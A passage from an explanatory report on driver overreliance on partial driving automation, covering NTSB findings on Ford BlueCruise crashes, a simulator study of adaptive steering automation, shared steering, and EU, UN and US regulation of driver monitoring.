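If the second explanation is right, the method would work less well in a car. A person who takes over the gauges sees malfunctions within minutes, but a driver who steers for ten minutes will almost certainly not come across a stopped car in the lane. Manual driving would restore the habit of looking ahead and give the driver's hands something to do, but it would not correct the belief that the automation can handle everything. It would also take away some of the convenience the driver paid for.

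Returning control only to people who are monitoring badly may be more efficient, but it requires measuring how well they monitor. The flight simulation could count the failures people missed. A car usually cannot, because it has no record of failures it did not detect. It would have to use gaze or torque instead, with the problems of each.

### Training drivers to expect failures

Training could target the same expectation directly, but explaining a system's limits does not seem to be enough. The test-track drivers knew about their system's limits, and the Tesla drivers had 90 minutes of instruction. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the two Ford crashes or in the earlier Level 2 crashes it investigated. It argues that drivers revise what they have been told as they gain experience, and drivers whose car handles every straight, quiet stretch of road learn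 that they can relax there.

People may learn more from seeing a failure than from hearing about one. In the studies that Manzey and his colleagues described, seeing a failure made people less likely to accept a computer aid's advice without checking it. But Singh, Singh and Saha found that extra practice did not help their participants catch more failures.

A simulator could let a new owner experience the failure that matters, such as the car ahead changing lanes to reveal a stationary one while the automation keeps going. But the lesson may not last. A driver who sees one staged failure in ten hours of practice might expect failures at about that rate, but after 500 uneventful hours on the road, that driver has seen one failure in 510 hours. A driver who remembers that the failure was staged may discount it sooner. Repeating the training would help, but private drivers, unlike pilots, have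 no regular simulator sessions, and no experiment described here has followed drivers for months after exposing them to failures.

Drivers also learn from the product itself. The NTSB cites a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli of people who owned Level 2 cars from three makers. Depending on the maker, 12% to 52% of owners were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. Some of that gap may reflect who buys which car, but training is unlikely to correct an impression that the carmaker's own name for the system or its advertisements created.

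### Automation that steps in when the driver looks away

Partial automation normally steers while a person watches. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested the reverse, in which the driver steers and the automation takes over when the driver looks away. They compared this with fully manual driving and with a "forced" arrangement, in which the automation steers only while the driver is looking at the road.

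Many Level 2 cars do something similar to forcing control back when a driver ignores warnings, even though it sounds perverse to hand the steering to someone known to be looking elsewhere. Some of the 103 Tesla users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) described the car switching its automation off because it had classified them as inattentive.

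Thirty-one people drove a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h in each of the three ways. Six times per drive, a beep signaled them to change a CD, which required their eyes as well as their hands. The automation responded after they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds, and returned to its usual state once they had looked back for a total of about 4.5 seconds. The figures for lane position and workload are medians.

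| | By hand | Automation as backup | Forced back to manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload, out of 100 | 47 | 32 | 47 |
| People who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The forced arrangement had the smallest average error because the automation steered 76% of the time, but the largest extreme errors because it stopped steering when people most needed it. These errors typically took the centre of the car over the edge of the 5-metre-wide lane at least once. They were partly due to the simulator, whose steering wheel did not turn with the automation, so the car could jerk when control returned to the driver. The worst errors with forced control were clearly larger than those with the backup, but not clearly larger than those when people steered by hand.

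The backup suits divided attention well because it leaves drivers with a task that visibly suffers when they neglect it, and protects them when they do. However, people relied on it, looking away more than when driving by hand and doing slightly better at changing CDs. Cabrall and colleagues had hoped that forcing people back to manual control would keep their eyes on the road, but drivers seemed to look away slightly more with this approach than when driving by hand.

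The simulated road had no other traffic, and the automation never failed. The experiment therefore shows that a car can hold its lane while the driver changes a CD, as partially automated cars already do, but it didn't test whether the driver or the system would notice a stopped car. To respond to one while the driver is distracted, the backup would have to detect hazards as well as steer, and a system that could do so reliably might as well be on all the time, as emergency braking is.

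### Keeping the driver steering, or relieving them of watching

Carmakers could also avoid the problem by not having drivers only watch while the car does the driving. They could leave more of the driving to the driver or build cars that need no supervision.

Shared steering keeps some of the work with the driver. The car helps to hold the lane but drifts a little within it, and yields easily when the driver turns the wheel. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura in which this made lane-keeping less precise but kept drivers more engaged. The drift is noticeable, so it discourages people from leaving everything to the car. The gauge experiments gave little reason to make automation less reliable to keep people alert, but shared steering is a smaller sacrifice, since the car loses a few centimetres of accuracy and can still brake as well as before.

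Volvo drivers using adaptive cruise control, who still had to steer, spent no more time on visual-manual activities than when driving by hand, which also suggests that having to steer holds attention. But shared steering doesn't help keep drivers attentive in a hands-free system. Ford's cars allowed drivers to make small steering corrections without switching the automation off, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver seemed only to be resting her forearms on it. To require steering, carmakers that sell hands-free driving would have to give up the feature their customers are paying for.

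Level 3 automation lets the driver stop watching, which works if the car detects nearly every failure and gives enough warning. A Level 2 car, whose driver must still watch, can be made to handle more of its own failures, which leaves fewer for an inattentive driver to miss. The NTSB found that drivers could switch off the Ford's emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and that the hands-on version worked at up to 113 mph, far above the speeds at which such braking is reliable. Limiting automation to speeds at which the car can stop for a stationary vehicle would have addressed the San Antonio failure without requiring more attention from the driver. Since 2024 Euro NCAP has tested how adaptive cruise control responds to stationary vehicles, now at speeds of up to 130 km/h.

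### What the rules require in late 2026

Since 2024, the European Union has required new car models to have a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, and since July 2026 the rule has covered all new cars. It applies whether the driver or the automation is steering. This is sensible because distraction is dangerous in both cases, and drivers who get the same warnings in both have less reason to think they can pay less attention when the automation is steering.

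UN Regulation No. 171, which came into force in September 2024, sets conditions for approving Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and stop if the driver still doesn't respond. Unlike under the Level 3 rules, the driver remains responsible throughout, and so still has to supervise the system and can still be distracted while doing so.

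The United States writes its own vehicle standards and had none for driver monitoring when the NTSB reported on the Ford crashes in March 2026. The NTSB investigates and recommends but cannot make rules. In letters sent that April, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require monitoring in all new Level 2 cars that would:

- warn about short glances that add up over a longer period;
- distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it;
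- time its warnings, with more than one kind of signal, to keep looks away short.

It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit speeding. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on maximum speeds for automation and on designs that keep drivers engaged.

Until then, NHTSA's work on monitoring had been mostly research. In 2020 the NTSB had asked it to develop standards with SAE International. In 2025 NHTSA told investigators that SAE had shown little interest but that NHTSA could develop the standards alone, and it presented some first results that November. The NTSB accepted this as progress and replaced its old requests with the new ones.

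The agency has been more active in investigating particular cars. Shepardson reports that in March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, because the system might fail to detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor. A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, covers traffic violations and crashes. Both mainly concern the car's behavior, though better warnings would also help a driver who had looked away. When Krishnamoorthi raised the issue of the sleeping drivers in September, neither the department nor NHTSA immediately responded to requests for comment.

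### The carmakers' case

Carmakers can argue that monitoring is improving without a US rule. In *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026), Ford said that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations.

The NTSB partly supports this case. It says Ford improved on torque sensing alone by adding a camera, and it praises Ford for confining hands-free driving to mapped highways. It had earlier asked six other carmakers to replace systems that relied only on torque, and it considers five of their responses acceptable. Tesla's cabin cameras can now detect a phone in the driver's hand, which the cars in the IIHS and MIT study did not do.

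The NTSB criticised the system's design, which weakens Ford's point about defects. Ford had set the timer to restart after a 0.2-second look. Independent ratings did not reveal the problem either. IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, but they disagreed about some other cars, which suggests that testers have not yet settled what good monitoring is.

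Most of this evidence concerns what the equipment can detect. Carmakers would have a stronger case if they showed that drivers with the newer systems take fewer long looks away or react sooner to hazards. Many could test this by changing their cars' software remotely. Ford or Tesla, for example, could give a randomly chosen half of its cars a two-second reset and compare how drivers in the two groups brake when traffic ahead has stopped.
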